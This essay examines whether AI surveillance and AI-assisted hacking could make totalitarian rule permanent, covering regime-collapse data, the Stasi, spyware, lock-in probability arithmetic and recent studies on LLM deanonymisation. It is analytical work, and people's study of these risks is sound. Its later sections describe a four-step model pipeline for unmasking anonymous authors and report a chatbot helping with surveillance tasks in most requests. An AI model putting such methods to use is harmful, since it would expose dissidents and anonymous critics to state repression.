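# Totalitarian lock-in through AI surveillance and AI-assisted hacking: the argument, the evidence, and whether citizens could resist

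## How totalitarian regimes watched their people, and how they ended

Totalitarian lock-in is the idea that a totalitarian government could become very hard or even impossible to remove. Most totalitarian governments of the twentieth century lasted no more than a few decades. Some writers think AI could change that, because governments could use it to watch a whole population at once and break into the devices where people keep their secrets. Whether those writers are right depends partly on how earlier totalitarian governments fell, and on how much work surveillance took when people had to do all of it.

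### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

A government is authoritarian if the public cannot remove it through free and fair elections. Argentina, for example, had an authoritarian government from 1976 to 1983, when it was run by a junta, a committee of senior military officers.

Totalitarian rule is the extreme form, in which rulers concentrate power and also claim control over all of social and private life, usually in the name of an ideology. The Soviet Union is the usual example. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, class it as an "ideocracy", a regime whose ideology promises followers a utopian future. They count a country as a communist ideocracy if it officially claims to be communist or socialist and if a Leninist party bans the opposition and controls society and the economy.

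The line between the two is blurry in practice. Kailitz and Stockemer note that in the later years of communist regimes, more and more officials only paid lip service to the doctrine, so a country can keep the totalitarian label long after its elite has stopped believing. The label also doesn't measure cruelty. Military governments like Argentina's are rarely totalitarian, yet in *Military Rule*, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) conclude that military rulers are more likely than civilian dictators to commit human rights abuses.

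### How such regimes ended

A regime often survives the fall of its dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests they have to respect. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime survived. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

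Military defeat is the bluntest way out. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended when the Allied armies overran it in 1945.

Foreign intervention can also end a totalitarian regime without a world war. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people, lost power in 1979 when neighbouring Vietnam invaded. Vietnam then installed another communist government, so Cambodians remained under authoritarian rule.

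Popular revolt has an equally mixed record. Mass protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, but Muslim clerics replaced his monarchy with a new autocracy. Similar protests forced the Tunisian dictator Zine Ben Ali to flee in January 2011. The officers and civilians who had once backed him then helped move the country to democracy, which lasted about a decade.

Insiders can also remove a ruler by taking power themselves in a coup, as General Idi Amin did in Uganda in 1971 when he ousted the civilian president, Milton Obote. Elite defection can be slower and quieter, with officers, officials or party leaders withdrawing their support until nobody carries out the ruler's orders. Kailitz and Stockemer mention the last years of the Soviet Union as an example, but argue that such defections are rarer in communist regimes than in other one-party states.

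The last way is failed succession. After Bolivia's president, General René Barrientos, died in 1969, the army commander seized power from the president's constitutional successor, a civilian. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a dictator's death is especially likely to set off a crisis when he had concentrated great power in his own hands. This makes sense because a successor inherits less when the system depends on one man.

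These categories overlap. Tunisia's dictator faced a revolt, but his own elite then cooperated with the change, which mattered a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, classifies the Soviet collapse under succession because the union fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, but it could equally be classified under elite defection.

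80,000 Hours also writes that totalitarian regimes have "inevitably" fallen to some mix of foreign rivals, internal resistance and succession trouble. That word seems too strong, because the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has already handed power from father to son twice. There have also been few fully totalitarian regimes, and the cases from Iran, Tunisia, Uganda and Bolivia come from the wider group of authoritarian regimes. These cases show that a regime can fall in each of these ways, but not that every totalitarian regime eventually must.

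Some autocracies end without force, when they lose an election or insiders change the rules. Nepal's king, for example, agreed to a constitutional monarchy in 1991. In data collected by Geddes and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the regimes that ended without coercion gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended through invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency. The researchers warn that they have not controlled for other causes, and milder regimes in calmer countries may simply be the ones that negotiate. But coercion played a part in more than 60 percent of the falls of dominant-party regimes, where a ruling party controls policy and appointments, and in more than 80 percent of the falls of personalist regimes, where a single ruler does.

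### How long they lasted

The same data set covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, meaning that half lasted longer and half ended sooner. Type makes a big difference:

- Military and personalist regimes had a median life of only eight years.
- Dominant-party regimes and monarchies lasted much longer. Geddes and colleagues describe their durations as similar to those of whole autocratic "spells", unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule that may contain several regimes. The median spell was 23 years by one standard measure.

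About 13 percent of military regimes fell in any given year, against about 2 percent of monarchies. If those rates never changed, a military regime would last about eight years on average and a monarchy about fifty. The claim that AI could block the ways regimes end means that this yearly risk could drop close to zero and stay there.

That data set has no "totalitarian" category, so the 14-year figure mostly describes ordinary authoritarian governments. Kailitz and Stockemer's research is more relevant. Using data for 1946 to 2009, they find that communist ideocracies and monarchies in which the monarch really rules are the most durable kinds of autocracy, even after accounting for factors such as wealth, economic growth and repression. Their explanation is that senior party officials and princes would probably lose everything in a change of regime, so they have reason to defend the existing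 regime even if they privately reject its doctrine.

Military regimes have guns and discipline, yet they don't last as long as democracies or other autocracies. Geddes and colleagues point out that most military dictators who lose office lose it to fellow officers, and that military regimes facing an economic crisis or active popular opposition often negotiate a return to the barracks. Military regimes whose leaders later set up a civilian party survived three times as long on average as those without one. This seems like decent evidence that force alone is a poor guarantee of long rule, and that the loyalty of insiders matters a lot.

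### Surveillance by human labour: the Stasi

Rulers who fear defection and revolt want to know who is planning them. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, took surveillance about as far as anyone has with human labour. Historians know the Stasi unusually well because Germany opened its files after reunification.

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and another 189,000 informants, in a country of 16.4 million. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, puts that at one employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one for every 595 for the Soviet KGB. Including informants, roughly one East German in 59 was working for the Stasi. Probably more than half a million people served as informants from 1950 onward.

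The methods were laborious. According to the BStU, the archive that keeps the files, officers inspected mail, eavesdropped on government critics and secretly broke into their homes. They also tried to break up opposition groups from inside. The harshest of these measures were known as *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), in which officers covertly interfered in a person's life to demoralise them into giving up political activity.

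The Stasi could reach anyone but did not watch everyone, so the BStU's description of the result as "total surveillance" of East German society can mislead. The central card file held information on six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and the files behind the cards ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes. Officers had to concentrate their time and equipment on chosen targets.

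Most of daily life left nothing to collect. Ordinary East Germans had no telephone at home, so wiretaps mainly caught international calls and the conversations of people such as diplomats. An informant could report only what people said within earshot. The surviving archive holds about 75,000 minutes of video, which sounds like a lot until one works it out: a single shop camera running day and night records as much in under eight weeks. (Stasi employees destroyed some of their material in 1989, so the original total was probably higher.)

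It was also hard to connect pieces of information. The Stasi began introducing computers at the end of the 1960s, and one of its databases later allowed archivists to trace which documents each foreign agent had delivered. But the archive still contains some 39 million index cards and about 325,000 feet of paper records. An officer would often have needed to guess that two suspects might have a friend in common, then look for the link.

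Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well to the end, and he rejects the idea that the Stasi was overwhelmed by its own files. He blames an ageing party leadership that did not act on the reports it received. He is in a good position to judge how the Stasi handled the information it had, but this does not settle how much the Stasi never heard.

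Fear partly made up for the limits of surveillance. Jedlitschka thinks the myth of an all-seeing service was the crucial element of power in East Germany. People who could not tell which colleagues were informers had to be careful around all of them.

### Encryption, zero-days and spyware

Much of what Stasi officers looked for in envelopes and flats is now on phones, and a government can get it through mass or targeted surveillance. Mass surveillance means collecting and examining information about a whole population without choosing suspects first, for example by copying everything that passes through an internet cable. Targeted surveillance means watching particular people chosen beforehand, such as one journalist and her sources. The Stasi's secret break-ins were targeted, and each took officers hours of work. Copying a cable's traffic costs about the same whether the cable carries the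 messages of a thousand people or a million.

End-to-end encryption makes the copied messages much less useful. It scrambles a message so that only the devices at the two ends can read it. Each phone creates a matching pair of very long numbers, called keys, then keeps one private and sends the other out openly. Each phone combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both phones the same secret number for scrambling and unscrambling messages. Anyone who sees only the public keys cannot work out the secret number in any practical amount of time. The messaging company passes along text it cannot read, so a government gains little by ordering it to hand over the contents. The company may still be able to see who wrote to whom and when.

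Many services use a weaker kind of encryption. They scramble messages on the way to the company's computers and unscramble them there, which leaves a readable copy that a court, a government or a thief could obtain.

Even the strong kind of encryption protects a message only while it travels. The sender's phone holds the readable text before scrambling it, and the recipient's phone has to unscramble it to display it. Anyone who controls either phone can therefore read the message, as can a police officer holding an unlocked phone, and the recipient can take a screenshot of it.

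Attackers usually take control of a phone remotely by exploiting an error in its software, which runs to many millions of lines of code. A zero-day is a security flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker finds out, it can release an update that protects everyone who installs it from that flaw. Until then, even a careful owner with a fully updated phone is exposed. Each use of a zero-day risks someone noticing and reporting it, which gives attackers a reason to save it for important targets.

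Spyware is software that an intruder secretly installs on a device to read its contents or use its microphone, camera and location. Sometimes the victim has to tap a link, and sometimes the intruder needs a few minutes alone with the phone. The most feared kind arrives through zero-days that require no action from the owner. With deep enough access, spyware can read messages after the phone has decrypted them, so even encryption that works perfectly doesn't keep them from the intruder. Stasi officers did roughly the same thing when they broke into flats and hid microphones, but a phone goes wherever its owner goes and already holds years of messages.

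Encryption therefore pushes a government to target individual phones instead of tapping cables. It can try to avoid this by banning encrypted apps or by ordering manufacturers to build a way to read messages into every device. Otherwise it has to break into phones, which until recently meant paying scarce, skilled people to find security flaws.

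## The lock-in argument, premise by premise

The Stasi never had enough officers to watch everyone, and governments that wanted to read encrypted messages had to find the few people who could break into phones. Human labour set both limits. The lock-in argument starts from the idea that AI could remove them:

1. AI removes the limit on how many people a government can watch.
2. Automated hacking, in which AI systems find and use security flaws with little human work, opens what people still hide.
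3. Opposition needs secrets, so a government that can see everything can stop an opposition before it organises.
4. With the opposition gone, rulers can also close the other ways in which regimes end, such as coups, failed successions and foreign intervention.
5. Countries can therefore enter this condition but not leave it.

The first four are premises and the last is the conclusion. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, and none of those discussed below is responsible for all of it.

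### Where the premises come from

People worried about unlimited surveillance before AI existed. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), George Orwell imagined the telescreen, a television that also films the room. His characters can't tell when the police are watching, so they behave as if the police always are. The telescreen saves less labour than it seems to, because an officer still has to do the watching.

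AI could do the officer's job. In a chapter on nanotechnology for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder already expected cheaper computing to improve surveillance, and warned that a state that knew its people's every movement would have more power than any earlier repressive regime. A reader commenting on the online essay *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* argues that people used to reassure themselves that no government would bother to read all their email, but reading it all has become much cheaper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. They are AI-powered mass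 surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI.

People who know about cheap surveillance can avoid some of it by moving to encrypted apps. Automated hacking is supposed to close that gap. 80,000 Hours discusses cyber weapons, but mainly as a way to attack rival states or anyone who starts to build up power, which isn't quite the same as hacking every citizen's phone. The essay on persuasion comes closer. It claims that intelligence agencies can exploit flaws in operating systems and chips to reach the sensors in almost any American's devices, but there is little evidence behind this claim.

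The claim about secrets is easier to find. 80,000 Hours writes that surveillance could make it impossible to organise resistance, because a government could find a movement and suppress it before it became a threat. The idea is that every movement starts small. It is easier to arrest ten people planning a strike than a hundred thousand strikers, so a government that always learns of the first meeting can arrest the organisers before a crowd forms. This assumes that crowds grow out of planned meetings, and some may not.

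The fourth premise has the most to do. Orwell lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall, in a forbidden book that his hero reads:

- Outsiders conquer it.
- It governs so badly that the masses revolt.
- It lets a strong and discontented middle group form.
- It loses its self-confidence and its willingness to govern.

Surveillance helps a government prevent revolt. It probably also helps against threats from the government's own officers, whose messages it can read as easily as anyone else's. But surveillance at home doesn't stop a foreign army or keep a leader from losing belief in the system he runs. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still think that regimes will continue to end in those two ways.

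80,000 Hours therefore describes how AI could counter each threat. A government with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into obedience. Surveillance and automated weapons would suppress resistance. A dictator could avoid the problem of succession by ordering an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and could use many copies of the system and error-correcting software to keep those goals from drifting. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether AI could preserve goals in this way.

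### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

The most careful early version of the argument about how regimes end is "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in the same 2008 book. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He leans towards accident but admits that there are very few cases to go on. He says the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one case.

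Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and they were very secure even while they were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the popular idea that communism ended because it didn't work.

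In Caplan's account, the leaders changed. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but released most of the slave labourers and let people criticise Stalin, which demoralised the party faithful. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets soon after Mao's death. Gorbachev's moderate reforms then got out of control. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job. This seems a bit harder than he suggests, because he also says the party was struggling by the 1980s to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years.

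Caplan thinks successors softened mainly because freer countries existed next door. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent such doubts by cutting off contact, as North Korea did, but then it can't borrow ideas and slowly falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk.

That dilemma disappears if no free country is left. A world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have nothing to compare it with. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's novel, would be nearly as stable. In a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, he lists the two great dangers as any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any political movement towards world government, and does not include surveillance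 of ordinary citizens.

Caplan notes in passing that authoritarian rule has been durable and totalitarian rule has not, while Kailitz and Stockemer found that communist ideocracies were among the most durable autocracies. Both can be right, because Kailitz and Stockemer measure how long regimes last, and a regime can outlast its totalitarian period. The Chinese Communist Party has governed without a break since 1949, but Caplan counts Deng's reforms as the end of totalitarian rule, since the state stopped trying to control so much of people's lives. Totalitarian rule is a good deal easier to end by his standard, because a country can end it without removing the party that imposed it.

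### Ord, Reistad and the strength of the claim

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), treats a locked-in dystopia as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Ord distinguishes between dystopias that a small group enforces on everyone else, those that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to escape, and those that most people mistakenly want. Only the enforced kind needs anything like the surveillance argument to explain how it lasts, because a society can get stuck in the other two without secret police.

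In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a draft posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, in February 2026, Edson Reistad argues that stable totalitarianism might arrive before AI destroys humanity. He reasons that surveillance of everyone, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted policing all require weaker AI than human extinction through misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would. This is plausible as an account of how such a regime could start, but less convincing about how long one could last, because running a state faithfully for centuries after the dictator's death would require a far more capable AI than reading messages does.

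*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that fast AI progress could bring, and calls for institutions that prevent an "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power". Calling a concentration of power hard to reverse is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible to reverse.

### Hard to leave, likely to be entered, impossible to leave

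*Lock-in* means that a state of affairs has become very hard or impossible to reverse for a stated length of time. Suppose a country under totalitarian rule has a 1% chance of escaping it in each century. The chance that it is still under that rule is about 90% after 1,000 years but only 37% after 10,000, so it is fair to call the country locked in for the shorter period but not the longer one.

An *attractor* is a condition that a system tends to move into from many starting points and to return to after small disturbances. The standard example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from wherever you drop it and rolls back after a nudge, though a hard enough knock will send it over the rim. Writers also use the word loosely. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* calls covert research into manipulating people a "strong attractor state" because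 anyone with enough data can do it. That is a reason to expect people to start such research, but it doesn't tell us whether they could stop.

An *absorbing state* is a condition that a system can enter but has zero probability of leaving. The term comes from the mathematics of random processes, and the classic example is a gambler who can't borrow, so she can't place another bet once she runs out of money. The most extreme form of the lock-in claim is that totalitarian rule is an absorbing state, which no country could ever leave. It implies nothing about how likely countries are to become totalitarian.

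There are three claims here: that dictatorships are hard to leave, that democracies tend to become dictatorships, and that no regime with good enough surveillance could ever fall. Evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. North Korea's government has been very hard to remove, yet few countries have become like North Korea. By contrast, officers have seized power in many countries, but military regimes have tended to be short-lived. Evidence that surveillance helps dictators survive would support the first claim, but it would not show the second and would be far from showing the third.

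### The arithmetic of entry and exit

An inescapable condition may seem certain to trap everyone eventually, because even a small risk of entering it adds up over time. Suppose a free country has a 1% chance of falling into totalitarian rule each century and can never escape once it does. Its chance of staying free for ten centuries is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so there is about a 10% chance that it will have fallen by then. That chance rises to 63% after a hundred centuries and 95% after three hundred.

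In this example, the risk of the country becoming totalitarian at any given time is small and never grows. The cumulative risk approaches 100% only because the country always faces that risk and can never leave totalitarian rule once it begins.

Now suppose the country can get out. Call the chance of entry per century *p* and the chance of exit *q*. Over a long enough time the chance of being under totalitarian rule settles where movement in and movement out are equal. If a share *x* of many such countries is in that condition, then *p*(1 − *x*) enter in each century and *qx* leave. Setting these equal gives:

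*x* = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

With *p* at 1%, an exit chance of 1% gives a long-run share of 50%, and an exit chance of 10% gives about 9%. The table also shows the chance at two earlier dates for a country that starts out free.

| Chance of exit per century | Under totalitarian rule after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
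| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row is close to the historical record. The median spell of autocratic rule has lasted 23 years. If spells kept ending at that rate, about 95% would be over within a century, though totalitarian ones may last longer.

The entry chance is the same in every row, but the long-run result in the right-hand column ranges from near zero to certainty, depending almost entirely on the exit chance. The conclusion that all countries must end up under totalitarian rule therefore rests mostly on the assumption that the exit chance is exactly zero.

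Over a thousand years, however, a regime's chance of surviving is nearly the same whether its exit chance is zero or 1% per century. People who mainly worry about the next thousand years therefore need to show that AI could cut the exit chance from something like 95% per century to something like 1%, not that escape is impossible. The yearly exit chance would fall from about 3% to about 0.01%, a roughly 300-fold reduction. This is still a huge change, but evidence could at least bear on it.

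### When the rates change

The sums above assume the chances stay the same for thousands of years, which nobody has good reason to believe. The data on how autocracies end cover less than a century.

If the entry chance falls quickly enough, eventual lock-in is no longer certain, even if exit is impossible. For example, if the chance is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that because free countries get better at protecting themselves, the total chance of ever falling in is only about 2%. The entry chance could also rise, for instance if surveillance tools get cheaper and more governments buy them.

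A regime could last forever even if it might fall in any given century, provided its chance of falling shrinks fast enough. For example, a regime whose rulers learn from their mistakes might have a 50% chance of falling in its first century, 25% in its second, 12.5% in its third and so on. The chance that it never falls is then about 29%. Pointing out that no ruler's control is perfect therefore does not refute the lock-in argument.

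The chance of exit could just as easily rise with time. 80,000 Hours notes that new technologies could make it easier for people to share information and support resistance movements. An AI system that a dictator installs to preserve his rule might also encounter situations he never planned for, and more of these will arise the longer the system runs.

### When countries affect each other

The arithmetic also assumes that countries don't affect one another. On that assumption, if 190 free countries each have a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in, there is an 85% chance that at least one will do so in the first century, but it would typically take tens of thousands of years for all of them to. The same 1% therefore leads to very different predictions about whether some country gets locked in and whether the whole world does.

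Countries invade, copy, fund and inspire one another. 80,000 Hours expects most countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because its rise would be bad for them. David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, doubts this in a reply to the 80,000 Hours article. He points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and that Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea seem to have formed a loose alliance. He puts the autocracies' share of world output at very roughly 20 to 25 percent. If they protect each other, each new member makes it harder for the others' citizens to escape. They could also share surveillance tools, and a government that can't invent its own may be able to buy, copy or steal them.

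Caplan's worry about world government is, in effect, that a totalitarian country's chance of exit depends on how many free countries are left. Suppose its chance of exit each century is 10% multiplied by the share of countries that are still free. If every country is totalitarian, this chance is zero, so the world is in an absorbing state.

But if an accident outside the calculation frees 5% of countries, each of the others then has a 0.5% chance of escaping per century. Because there are so many of them, escapes easily outnumber new entries, and the free share grows until only about 10% of countries are totalitarian. Such a world can have no ordinary way out and still not be an attractor, because it doesn't return to its earlier state after a small disturbance. Caplan makes much the same point without numbers when he writes that secession would be the greater danger to a world of a few totalitarian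 states, because one country that broke away and liberalised could make all the rest look bad.

### How likely the writers think it is

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, this is about half a percent per century, so the 1% in the examples above is of a similar size. He repeats the figure in a post on Econlib (2008), where he warns that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could help bring about a worse catastrophe.

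His other odds are more informative, because they show what the 5% depends on:

- If the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%.
- If parents can cheaply and accurately screen embryos for personality traits and remain free to choose, he says 3%. If governments heavily regulate the same technology, he says 10%.

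Part of the first gap exists almost by definition, since a world with as many countries as today hardly has a world government. Even so, Caplan clearly thinks the number of countries matters far more than any particular invention.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is about 0.3%, which the organisation gives as 1 in 330.

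The middle number looks low. By the organisation's own account, about half the world's countries are autocracies, and several rulers have spent public money on trying to live longer. If a tool for permanent rule existed for decades, someone would very likely try to use it. Raising that guess to 90% brings the total to about 1.1%, or 1 in 90. The published estimate also seems to have changed a lot, since Althaus quotes it as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower than the current figure. Estimates that can change this much are mainly evidence of how little anyone knows about the risk.

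The three guesses are also about a regime that overcomes its rivals. 80,000 Hours describes a less dramatic route, in which the rulers of one large country use AI to entrench themselves at home and leave the rest of the world alone. It thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, but gives no separate probability. Althaus gives the closest estimate. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of it indefinitely and causes suffering on an enormous scale.

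## What AI can learn about people without breaking into anything

The lock-in argument starts from the premise that AI removes the limit on how many people a government can watch. Much of this surveillance requires no hacking, because people walk past cameras, carry phones that constantly contact the network, pay by card and argue online. Governments have had access to many of the resulting records for years but lacked the staff to make sense of them.

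### From a camera to a list of names

Suppose the police want to know who attended a banned rally. They have to collect a record of it, identify the people in it, link each person to other records, read what those people have been writing, and then decide whom to arrest.

Collecting data about people depends mostly on cheap hardware, so AI adds little to it. Cameras film whoever walks past, and phone companies log which mast each phone is using because they need to know where to send calls. Data brokers sell location histories from ordinary apps, and American government agencies are among the buyers. Social media posts are often public.

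Identifying people used to be slow, because an officer had to recognise a face or show a photograph around. Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and similar faces get similar lists. The software compares that list with those of stored photographs, such as passport pictures, and reports a match when two lists are close enough, by a threshold the police choose. At a rally, for example, a stricter threshold means the software misses more of the people who attended but wrongly names fewer people who didn't.

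Records that all contain a person's identity number are easy to link without AI. When one file had a nickname, another a car and a third a misspelt surname, a clerk used to have to work out whether they described the same person. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now make that judgement.

AI's ability to read has probably changed the most. Computers have long searched messages for particular words, but a search for "strike" also finds messages about bowling and lightning, and it misses a planned strike if the writer calls it "the thing on Monday". A language model can often identify what the writer means from the surrounding messages, in dozens of languages.

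Software can rank people by how suspicious they look, but someone still has to go and arrest them. A government may be able to identify all 50,000 people at a rally without being able to detain them all.

### The price of reading a city's messages

Suppose a city has a million residents and each writes 750 words of messages a day. That is probably more than most people write, but it makes the sums easy. Language models process text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word, so the city's 750 million words a day come to about a billion tokens.

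*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices. The documents averaged 751 words, and the model had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each one and explain why. That is about $27 per million tokens of text, including the written explanations. If looking for signs of dissent costs about the same, having the model read everything would cost the government $27,000 a day, or just under $10 million a year.

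Reading one day's messages at 250 words a minute would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts. The Stasi had about 5,500 full-time employees for every million East Germans, fewer than the city would need just to read each message once. At $10 an hour, the readers would cost $500,000 a day, about 18 times as much as the model.

The cost gap shrinks to about fourfold where wages are $2 an hour, so a poor dictatorship may gain less from the money it saves than from no longer having to recruit 6,000 readers and trust them all to keep quiet.

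The estimate could be too high or too low. A government could spend less by having a small, cheap model discard irrelevant messages and send only the rest to an expensive one. But some messages, such as "see you at the usual place", can't be understood without earlier ones. Rereading everyone's past month each day would multiply the text about thirtyfold, so a government would probably have the model keep a running summary of each person instead. The estimate also leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, which can be very high when they are end-to-end encrypted.

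AI may also save labour in building the surveillance system. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT directly for help with surveillance 55 times, and it complied 33 times. It helped design systems, profile individuals and write monitoring code, though getting 500 cameras to work together is harder than getting a plan.

Much of people's privacy has been protected only by the cost of watching them. Police could always have posted an officer on every corner to note who passed, but no city could afford it. Now shopkeepers film the pavement to deter thieves, and a city can get nearly the same result by connecting their cameras. Cheap AI can examine all of the recordings and interpret details that only an expert would once have noticed, which gives people a reason to record more. People can therefore lose privacy even if the government gains no new legal powers.

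That argument makes a strong case about what governments will be able to do. People who think governments will actually do it usually argue that they'll build the system to catch terrorists, then use it for other things because doing so costs little. That seems likely in some countries, but a law can forbid a search even if the search costs little.

### Naming anonymous authors

Many people criticise their government online under invented names. Deanonymisation, or working out who is behind an anonymous account or record, could take a skilled investigator hours per person.

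The simplest method is to show a model one text and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues did this with 18,677 texts that were either private or too recent for the models to have memorised who wrote them. The models had no web access and no list of suspects. The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Desai and colleagues had the reviewers' names because one of them had co-chaired the conference programme. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews. It also gave the right username for 31% of the recent Reddit comments it was shown.

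The results depended heavily on how much the author had already published. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for users with none. With short stories and novel excerpts, it named every author who had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but it correctly named the author of only 4% of the stories by people without a profile there.

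Most citizens write much less in public than a machine-learning researcher does, so the low figures apply to them. But the group at risk seems to be growing. When Fable 5.2 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on Reddit accounts it had rated only a little familiar rose from 8% to 38%, though there were only 19 such accounts.

Police would also need to know which answers to trust, and the models gave a confidence level with each one. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave about a quarter of its answers with at least 25% confidence, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Police could therefore discard the doubtful answers and still have a lot of fairly reliable names.

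A government that can't get access to the best American models would do much worse with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in this part of the study that anyone can download and run privately. It named the author of 5% of the ICML reviews, and 5.1% of its answers were wrong with high confidence. Refusals would be a small obstacle to a government that does have access, since even the two Claude models, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of documents.

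A model can also search for facts that people reveal about themselves. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web and carry out a series of steps on its own. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

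To search larger groups, the researchers built a process with four steps:

1. A model extracts personal details, such as jobs, places and interests, from each user's posts.
2. Software turns those details into lists of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and picks the likeliest.
4. A model gives the match a confidence score, so that the attacker can ignore weak ones.

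The researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They found 45% of the owners at a setting where 99% of the matches were correct. An older method, which compared fixed categories such as employer and city, found 0.1%. The researchers estimate that their process would still find about 45% among a million candidates if they accepted a 10% error rate, but this estimate extrapolates well beyond their data.

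Another of their tests is closer to the case of a dissident who abandons one account and opens another. They split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, then tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. They succeeded for about a third of users, and 99% of the matches they made were again correct.

These success rates probably overstate how often AI could identify people who are trying to hide. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also tested the agent on scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. It seems to have identified 9 of 33, but they could not fully verify the matches.

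Short everyday messages reveal less about who wrote them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous chatbot conversations with users whose earlier conversations they already had. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of general users. Even this required a setting that also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who weren't in their records. Half of the general users' conversations contained 45 words or fewer, so they resemble text messages more than a conference review does.

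Lermen and colleagues think that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and have mainly reduced the cost. But models may also use clues that people miss. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that they can pick up signs of authorship in scientific text that human reviewers can't reliably detect. Even a writer careful enough to leave out her home town can't remove habits she doesn't know she has. Having an AI rewrite the text helps somewhat. In Desai and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of another Claude model, Opus 5.5, on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%.

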